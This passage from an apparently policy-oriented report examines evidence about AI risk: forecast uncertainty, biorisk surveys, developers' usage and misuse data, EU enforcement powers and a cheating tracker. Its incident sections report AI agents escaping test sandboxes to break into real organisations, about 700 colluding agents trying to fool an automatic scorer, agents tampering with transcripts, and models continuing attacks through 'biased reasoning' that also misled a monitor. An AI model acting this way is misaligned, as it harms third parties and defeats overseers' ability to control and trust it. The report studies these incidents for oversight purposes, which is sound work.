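Multiplying uncertain estimates produces a much more uncertain one. Suppose a risk model has three independent steps, and an expert's estimate of each could be ten times too high or too low. If all three were wrong by the full amount in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 1,000. But independent errors partly cancel out. If the factor of ten marks the ends of a 95% interval, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is:

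10<sup>√(1² + 1² + 1²)</sup> = 10<sup>√3</sup> ≈ 54

If the central estimates for the three steps are 5%, 5% and 4%, they multiply to one in 10,000 a year, with a 95% interval from about one in 540,000 to one in 185. For an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people, the central estimate implies 10 expected deaths a year, but the interval runs from about 0.2 to 540. A regulator could reasonably ignore a risk at the lower end and treat one at the upper end as a serious public health problem.

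The average in this example is also seven or eight times the central estimate, because the possible values spread so widely that the few very high ones largely determine the average. A company that reports only its most likely value would therefore understate the expected harm, even if that value were an honest best guess.

Splitting a step into smaller ones reduces the combined uncertainty only if the smaller steps are easier to estimate. If six independent steps are each known to within a factor of three, the combined uncertainty falls from a factor of 54 to about 15. If each is still uncertain by a factor of ten, it rises to about 280, although the longer model would look more rigorous.

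Errors are often correlated. Someone who overestimates attackers' skill will probably be too pessimistic about several steps, which moves the combined factor from 54 towards 1,000. Murray and colleagues allow for this in their simulations, which repeatedly draw random values for the inputs. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, so an expert's consistent pessimism carries through to the result instead of being averaged out at every step.

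### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

Another approach is to ask people for the final probability directly and see how it changes under different assumptions. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on general topics. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

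The question was how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether deliberately or by accident. The median expert's answers, as reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, were:

| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
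| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. The experts estimated that the safeguards in the last row would remove about 90% of the risk that AI had added, but nobody has tested the combination. The safeguards are measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), a requirement that frontier models not be available for download, and a legal duty on companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The second safeguard is not in place, because developers have continued to release strong open-weight models.

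Most of the experts expected AI to reach the capabilities in the study between 2030 and 2040. But when the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio ran the troubleshooting test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025.

o3's result does not imply that the risk is now 1.5%. Someone who expects a capability in 2035 may assume that an AI with it could also do many other things. If the capability arrives early and without most of those other abilities, it may be less dangerous than that person expected. A survey the same institute carried out after o3's result suggests that forecasters saw it this way. Its median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different participants, so the comparison is rough.

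Waiting will not show which figure is right. It would take about 250 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1. A single epidemic in 2028 would favour 1.5% by only 5 to 1.

### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

In the Active Site trial, novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI models. Forecasts about the trial are a rare case that researchers could score within months. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the novices in each group, with and without AI models, would complete all three core tasks.

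| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' median lay between those of the other two groups. Forecasters overestimated the novices and, above all, the models. METR points out that novices' ability without AI had been a major point of disagreement, so the results from the group without access to models were also informative.

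The result is uncertain because it rests on only nine completions. For people with AI models, the trial is compatible with a true completion rate of roughly 1% to 13%, so the overall forecast of 27% was clearly too high. For the internet group, the range is about 2% to 15%, so the forecast of 12% may have been fairly accurate.

Parry and colleagues conclude that the virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, which is true for completion rates. However, the virologists may have been closer on how much AI helps, which matters more for regulation. Their median forecasts imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters, and the measured ratio was 0.79. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so neither comparison is a strong reason to prefer one kind of forecaster.

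Three months later, 65 of the forecasters, now knowing the results, again estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest change is reasonable, since the trial covered one route to an outbreak and couldn't rule out a moderate effect. The estimates also became much more similar. At first, the middle half had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. But the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, which may have brought their estimates closer together without making them more accurate.

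The survey also recorded in advance how respondents would react to a different result, which makes an unwelcome finding harder to explain away. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. If half of them succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

The median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would complete the tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasters gave a figure between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. That range is remarkably narrow for a trial in which one extra success among 77 people would change the rate by 1.3 percentage points. The forecasters may also have overcorrected, because the reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants.

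At least in mid-2025, forecasters seem to have underestimated how well models do on tests and overestimated what people can do with them in practice. Experts in the epidemic study thought AI would take much longer to match virologists on a test than it did, while those in the trial thought it would help novices much more than it did. A regulator therefore can't correct expert forecasts by making all of them more alarming or all of them less so.

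### Whether to act before the harm occurs

Regulators have to decide what to do with estimates this uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI develops quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to severe harm.

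One answer is to require demonstrated harm before regulating. The best argument for this is that nearly any rule can look justified if a speculative catastrophe is large enough. If a risk model allows chances of both one in 540,000 and one in 185, which lead to very different policies, officials have wide freedom to choose the number that suits them. Rules also have drawbacks that are easier to observe than their benefits. For instance, safeguards against biological misuse sometimes block legitimate questions from scientists.

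Published research gives this view some support. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review, found that studies were often speculative or limited in their methods and transparency. The Active Site trial then found a smaller effect than most forecasters had expected. If governments had based strict rules on the forecasts, they would have relied on a prediction of 27% when the result was 5.2%. Carey, who does favour regulating general-purpose AI, adds that a legal duty to manage "systemic risk" can look like action without settling whether the risk exists or how far it extends.

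The argument against waiting for proof is that, for rare and severe harms, proof would come only after the catastrophe had happened. If the true risk of an epidemic were 1.5% a year, there would still be about an 86% chance of a decade without one. Requiring proof also gives companies a reason not to look for it, since they run most of the tests and hold most of the data.

METR argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good filters take months to develop and early use helps developers reduce wrongful refusals. Otherwise, a company that learned of a serious danger would have to either delay its model or release it with untested safeguards.

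The strength of each argument depends on the risk. Ransomware attacks are frequent, so a government that waited a year for better data on AI's contribution would probably get it, and society could survive the damage in the meantime. Waiting is much harder to defend for an engineered pandemic, which might come without smaller incidents to warn of it. Requiring demonstrated harm is therefore more reasonable for frequent, limited harms than for rare, irreversible ones, though a large attack on critical infrastructure would belong in the second group.

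The same forecast can justify one measure but not another, depending on how expensive and how easy to reverse each one is. In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts thought safeguards would lower the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. For an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, this would prevent an expected 850 deaths a year, or 17 if the estimate were 50 times too high. Preventing 17 deaths a year might still justify screening DNA orders, which is fairly cheap and easy to reverse, but it would be a weak basis for banning the release of open-weight models.

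The DSA and the AI Act both cover foreseeable harm, so EU law does not require proof that harm has already occurred. The Code of Practice goes further and refers to the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. Its signatories accept that they should consider where current trends in AI development and adoption would lead. Companies must therefore examine unproven risks, but it remains unsettled how much evidence should be enough to stop a release.

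People on both sides can support rules whose main purpose is to produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, says policymakers could greatly help research by getting frontier developers to be more transparent and report more. Such rules are less burdensome than restrictions and remain useful if the danger turns out to be small. They work best if regulators decide beforehand how they would respond to the evidence. A government could announce, for example, that it will require stronger safeguards if a repeat of the Active Site trial finds that AI raises novices' completion rate by 15 percentage points. METR says the implications of an effect of that size would now be easier to judge.

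## Usage data and incidents as evidence about AI models

Before a model is released, forecasters have to guess how often people will misuse it. Once it is in use, its developer has records of what people ask it to do and can count some kinds of misuse directly. In the summer of 2026, developers also disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' computers. There is now some direct evidence about exposure and harm, though most of it comes from the developers themselves.

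### Studying conversations without reading them

Anthropic's published method is *Clio*, which *Clio* (2024) presents as a way to find patterns in millions of conversations without human reviewers having to read them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private details might still leak out, describes the main steps:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
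2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions into clusters.
3. The system drops clusters with few conversations or users (fewer than 50 conversations, for example) and summarises the rest.
4. A second check by a language model grades each summary for privacy, from 1 if it contains names or other identifiers to 5 if it contains only general details.

Anthropic compares the result to Google Trends, which reports what people search for in aggregate. The system works well for common uses, such as coding or homework, but the third step hides rare ones. If Anthropic ran it on a million conversations and 49 were about making a pathogen, no cluster would show them. At that rate, a service with a billion conversations would have 49,000 about making a pathogen. The threshold protects users' privacy, but it makes the absence of dangerous clusters poor evidence that nobody is asking dangerous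 questions.

The descriptions also cover only what people typed, so a student's question about a software flaw can look the same as an attacker's.

### Users in distress

For a known problem, a developer can search for specific signs instead of waiting for a cluster to appear. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of three kinds of worrying use of ChatGPT:

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
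|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people and 0.07% was about 560,000. The share of messages is lower than the share of users, even where it is defined more broadly, because someone in crisis also sends many messages about other things. The share of users is the better measure of how many people are at risk, but it covers only a week. The share over a year would be higher because different people go through a crisis at different times.

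OpenAI rightly warned that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change the figures a great deal. If its method wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the users who were not suicidal, those errors alone would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%. The method can also undercount, because people who hide their distress don't appear in the figures.

The estimates are evidence of exposure, meaning how many vulnerable people depend on ChatGPT responding well. Even if they were perfectly accurate, they would not show that ChatGPT causes distress. Among 800 million people, many would be in crisis in any week without a chatbot, and some may turn to one because they are already unwell. To find out whether ChatGPT makes them better or worse, researchers would need something like a randomised trial of different versions of the model.

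### Misuse that developers detect

Developers also publish accounts of criminals and states they have caught using their models. The best-known is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a handful. This is much stronger evidence than a capability test, because the attackers and victims were real. But Anthropic published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or code samples, that other organisations could have looked for in their own records. Outsiders therefore had little way to confirm the account or find further victims.

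Sometimes a developer has to infer that AI was involved. In May 2026 Google disclosed that an unknown attacker had a working exploit that used a previously unknown flaw to bypass two-factor authentication. Google said the attacker had "likely developed" the exploit with AI, according to The Hacker News. This inference is weaker evidence than a record of the conversation in which a model wrote the code.

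In a civil lawsuit, Google also alleged that a China-based network called Outsider Enterprise had used Gemini and other AI tools to help build phishing websites. According to the entry in the AI Incident Database's *Google Cloud*, the network sent 2.5 million messages to Android phones in two weeks and cheated hundreds of thousands of people. These numbers measure the whole operation. Criminals ran phishing sites long before chatbots, so Google could work out Gemini's share of the damage only if it knew how many sites the network could have built without Gemini.

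A count of detected cases is hard to interpret for another reason:

detected cases = actual cases × share detected

As with removal counts on social networks, a rise in detected misuse may reflect more misuse or better detection. The count also leaves out anyone who used an open-weight model on their own computer, and careful attackers who split their work between several services.

A developer could estimate some of what it misses if it has two separate ways of finding misuse. Suppose an automated filter finds 60 abusive accounts, tips from outside find 30, and 20 accounts are on both lists. If the two methods are independent, the estimated total is:

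60 × 30 / 20 = 90

The company has found 70 different accounts, so about 20 remain undetected. Both methods probably catch the same clumsy attackers, so the true number is probably higher. Ecologists have long used this technique to count animals, and it would make misuse reports much more informative.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The incidents of summer 2026 differ from ordinary misuse because nobody had asked the models to attack the organisations they broke into. All the incidents happened during tests of the models' hacking ability, with safeguards switched off.

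| Developer | Real systems entered | How the models got online | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and one other service | By exploiting an unknown software flaw | Hugging Face reported an attack, and OpenAI later identified its models as the source |
| Anthropic | Several organisations, in four incidents | A faulty test setup left the internet open | Anthropic reviewed its records and announced them |
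| Meta | One company | The same fault | Meta confirmed it in August |
| Google | Three companies | The same fault | Google confirmed it after a press report in September |

The OpenAI incident is the most serious. In its technical report, OpenAI describes a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in isolated environments but could fetch software packages from an internal store. From 8 July they used a flaw in that store to reach the internet. They then found login credentials exposed online, uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, ran code in 41 worker processes on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

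Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. It knew then that an AI agent was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, despite earlier warnings. On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package store, and it shut the store down. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were online again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals could have led to a quicker response.

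OpenAI's report also shows that this behaviour can occur when nobody has told a model to hack. In May, during training, an agent that was supposed to complete a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked files, so it tried to break out through the same package store. It failed, but by the end of the month, agents in other training runs were reaching the internet after being given ordinary tasks that happened to be impossible.

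OpenAI let three outsiders examine part of the episode. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. Early news coverage had described it as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed honestly, and the test designers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets.

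This is the best outside evidence about any of the incidents, but it has several limits:

- OpenAI chose the dates in scope, and could redact any non-public information. The investigators said where they thought a redaction mattered.
- They had six days on site and couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved.
- They had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol had itself taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out deception.
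- In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had tampered with the record, so that it showed one command when they had run another.

The tampering was small in scale and easy to spot, but it is a new difficulty for this kind of evidence. Someone investigating a platform can worry that the company has edited its records, but doesn't usually have to consider whether the content on the platform has edited them.

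The agreed scope excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training and how far the security breach extended. In July, Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face, the victim, was much more forthcoming than OpenAI, the developer. OpenAI narrowed that gap when it published its full report a month later.

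### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported three break-ins. The outside firm Irregular had built the tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after identifying the target as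 real.

Anthropic had reached two victims by then, and neither had noticed anything. If that is typical, searching for victims' complaints would miss many such incidents.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a model not behaving as intended), because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. It found that Mythos 5 carried on even when the signs that it was online were clearer, and stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

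The reruns also weakened the most reassuring finding, that the research model had stopped by itself. Anthropic had taken some comfort from this in July, but in most of the reruns the model kept attacking. A single transcript shows what a model did once, which can be quite different from what it usually does.

By September, a fourth incident was known, dating from January 2026. The first search had missed it because some transcripts weren't in the set. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like, which may have made them easier to find. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

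### Meta and Google

Much less is known about the other two companies. Meta said in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service after a mistake by Irregular gave it internet access. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), citing The Information, adds that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed something inside the hacked company's systems. Meta declined to give further details, according to WUWM (2026).

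Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google learned of the break-ins in late July but confirmed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal had the story. According to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026), Google had felt that the hacks did not require public disclosure. Gemini reportedly stopped each time it reached a real company, but this deserves less weight as evidence than it would have in July, before Anthropic's reruns.

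Public registers of incidents don't fill the gap, because they mostly depend on the same news stories. The OECD's monitor has at least three entries that cover Meta's single breach, so a count of entries would overstate the number of incidents. Two of the entries also disagree about the damage. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classes the altered systems as harm to property. The third, OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026), combines the breach with an unrelated court ruling.

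### What a few incidents say about frequency

The rate of such incidents depends almost entirely on the denominator. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved six of the 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got online, or about one in 23,500. A fourth incident brought the total to seven runs, or about one in 69 million of all 481 million transcripts. Most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, so the second rate is a poor measure of the danger of a hacking test.

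A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which the model had open internet access and could reach a real target but not the intended one. Anthropic hasn't published that number. It has simulated the situation, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The models may have recognised that the simulations weren't real, so the true rates could be lower. The incidents were rare mainly because the circumstances were rare, so they could become more frequent if those circumstances become common.

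The count is also less informative than it looks because the incidents weren't independent. Anthropic's four incidents, Meta's one and Google's three all resulted from the same fault at Irregular, which says it has since fixed it. The eight incidents are therefore closer to one observation of a bad test setup than to eight observations of how often models go wrong. Projecting them forward would overstate the risk from that fault and provide no information about future faults. Even if Anthropic's four incidents had been independent, they would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a long-run average of anywhere from about one to ten over the same period.

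At least two cases had other causes, which closing one accidental connection doesn't address. OpenAI's agents got out on their own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

The incidents show that current models can break into real organisations, and sometimes will without anyone intending it. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, where safeguards are on. Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. Another of its monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions, because it also treated the model's written claims to be in a simulation as true. Removing that reasoning raised the share of actions the monitor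 flagged from about 1% to about 50%.

The number of other developers that have had similar incidents is unknown, because the four companies each decided what to look for and what to publish. It is also unclear whether any victims were in the EU. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about this, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

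### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

OpenAI will soon be legally required to produce some of this evidence for one chatbot, ChatGPT. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users, three and a half times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that this figure covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function, so the total number of EU users is higher.

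OpenAI has four months from notification of the decision to comply with the duties. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as January 2027. News reports disagree about the date. Stanciuc's (2026) *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* also gives OpenAI four months, but its summary puts the deadline at the end of November, a month too early.

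From then on, OpenAI has the same duties as other very large services, including yearly risk assessments, independent audits, data access for researchers and a public repository of advertisements. The risk assessments must cover users' mental well-being, among other things. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that they should also cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects news publishers.

It is unsettled whether the assessment must cover conversations that don't search the web. Most people experience ChatGPT through its chat function, and the designation decision doesn't seem to separate chat from search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including chat because Article 34 covers a service's "related systems". However, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging, which suggests that a designation can cover only part of an app.

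The argument for inclusion seems strongest for the model itself. If the same model writes answers with and without a web search, OpenAI can hardly assess its behavior in only one of those cases. The argument is weaker for harms that arise only in long private conversations. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night about suicide may never trigger a search, and on a narrow reading OpenAI could leave that person out of its assessment. That reading would exclude much of the use that OpenAI's own mental health estimates describe.

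Researchers will also find a chatbot harder to study than a social network. The DSA entitles them to data that is publicly accessible on the service, but ChatGPT writes each answer for one user, and hardly anyone else sees it. Researchers can question ChatGPT from test accounts to learn, for example, how it responds to someone who describes a crisis, but they can learn how many people do this only from OpenAI's records.

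## How regulators and outsiders check claims about AI models

Most of what the public knows about the break-ins of summer 2026 comes from the companies whose models carried them out. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to question these companies and, if necessary, test their models itself. People outside government have no such powers, so what they can check depends largely on the access a company gives them.

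### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets the Commission request the documents that the act requires a provider to write, and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. It can therefore ask about a test that a company ran but left out of its published report.

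According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 isn't enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. For these investigations, it doesn't have to request documents before evaluating the model.

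The details are in a regulation of July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Depending on the aims of the evaluation, the Commission can demand:

- the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds;
- the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs;
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

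The provider must remove technical constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation, which presumably include a filter that refuses the test questions. The Commission can also have the provider switch off any logging of the tests. Otherwise, the provider could read the questions and train its next model to do well on them.

In theory, these powers would let the AI Office repeat almost any test in a system card. They are much stronger than the rights of a vetted researcher under the DSA, who must name the data in advance and show that the project needs it.

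The same regulation partly sets how much evidence the Commission needs to stop a release. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, one that holds up on first examination, that the provider has broken the act. It couldn't use this provision against a dangerous model whose provider had followed every rule.

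The AI Office also has less leverage over older models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so the account is first-hand but not neutral.

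Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients of the EU requests across the US, Europe and Asia. Most seem to have received questions only about copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer safety questions. The Commission asked how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release.

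By October, the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the main questions: how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

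Only the companies can say how many incidents there were, and a count alone would be hard to trust, since Anthropic's first search of its own records missed an incident. The AI Office could ask Anthropic to test its search by hiding 100 invented incidents among its transcripts and having staff who don't know where they are look for them. If the staff found 60, the four real incidents found so far would suggest a true total of six or seven.

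The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines for breaching the act can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc. In these cases, the AI Office was therefore still relying on what the companies told it and had not yet tested a model.

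### The dispute over research before release

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The act's duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which it defines to exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (Springlex, *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*). Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the law because they all happened during testing.

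According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans take the opposing view, that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support because it requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development, release and use. The duty to assess development risks would be much narrower if nothing before release counted, but it would still cover the development companies continue to do after releasing a model.

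The exemption also seems to depend on whether the model is on the market, not on what the company was doing with it. A model already on sale is still a general-purpose model while it is being tested. Anthropic's incidents involved at least two models that it has released, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, and whether the exemption could apply to them depends on whether each was on the market when it was tested. The exemption is a much better defence for Anthropic's unreleased research model, and for OpenAI, most of whose agents ran on an unreleased model.

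If a court adopts the narrow reading, the AI Office could demand employee-level access to a model that anyone can buy but might have no right to information about a more capable model the company uses only internally. That would be odd for a law whose definition of systemic risk starts from the most advanced capabilities. But it may be what the lawmakers wrote, and only a court can settle which reading is correct.

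### Who would run the AI Office's tests

The AI Office has the power to demand far more tests than its staff can carry out. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan gives a similar figure of 36 people for the enforcement team. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office significantly under-resourced and cites the policy group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

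The EU is trying to obtain more capacity. In July 2026 the Commission's technology chief, Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, announced a call to expand its ability to evaluate AI, especially in cybersecurity, with the aim of having this in operation by 2027. Until then, it can draw on a few other sources of expertise:

- The Scientific Panel advises on evaluation methods. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* mentions a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping control and becoming harder to monitor.
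- Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, supports model testing as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).
- The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation on its behalf, including members of the panel.

A tool for whistleblowers may be as useful as any of these, because employees can tell regulators which records to ask for. Regulators can request only records they have some reason to think exist, and the academics who worked with Meta had the same difficulty.

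Appointing outside experts depends on finding qualified people who are independent of the developers, and there aren't many. Hjalmar Wijk, who helped investigate OpenAI's agents with OpenAI's permission, is also on the Scientific Panel. This isn't improper, but it shows how small the field is. When the Commission appoints an evaluator, it must consider any contracts the evaluator has had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. Applying this rule strictly might exclude many of the people who know the models best.

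The AI Office is also working on a way to score evaluators that companies hire. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop, with experts from 19 organisations, on criteria for evaluators' qualifications and their financial and managerial independence. The AI Office could use such scores to decide how much weight to give a report when it lacks the staff to repeat the evaluation. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

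### What outsiders can test

Researchers, journalists and other governments can't compel anything under the AI Act. What they can establish depends mainly on which of four kinds of access they have.

| Access | Claims that outsiders can test | Claims that stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How often a released model misbehaves or refuses, and how it compares with rivals | What it could do without safeguards |
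| Downloadable weights | What the model can do after someone removes its safeguards or trains it further | How people use their own copies |
| Early or special access | What a restricted or unreleased model can do | Anything outside the agreed tests |
| Internal data | How many incidents the company's records contain, and how it responded | Whatever the company withholds or never recorded |

### The public interface and Gray Swan's tracker

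Anyone who can pay for a model can test how it behaves, as the Commission did with Temu's chargers. The security startup Gray Swan has done this for cheating, which means completing a task by unintended or unauthorised means. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) compares AI agents across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
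| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

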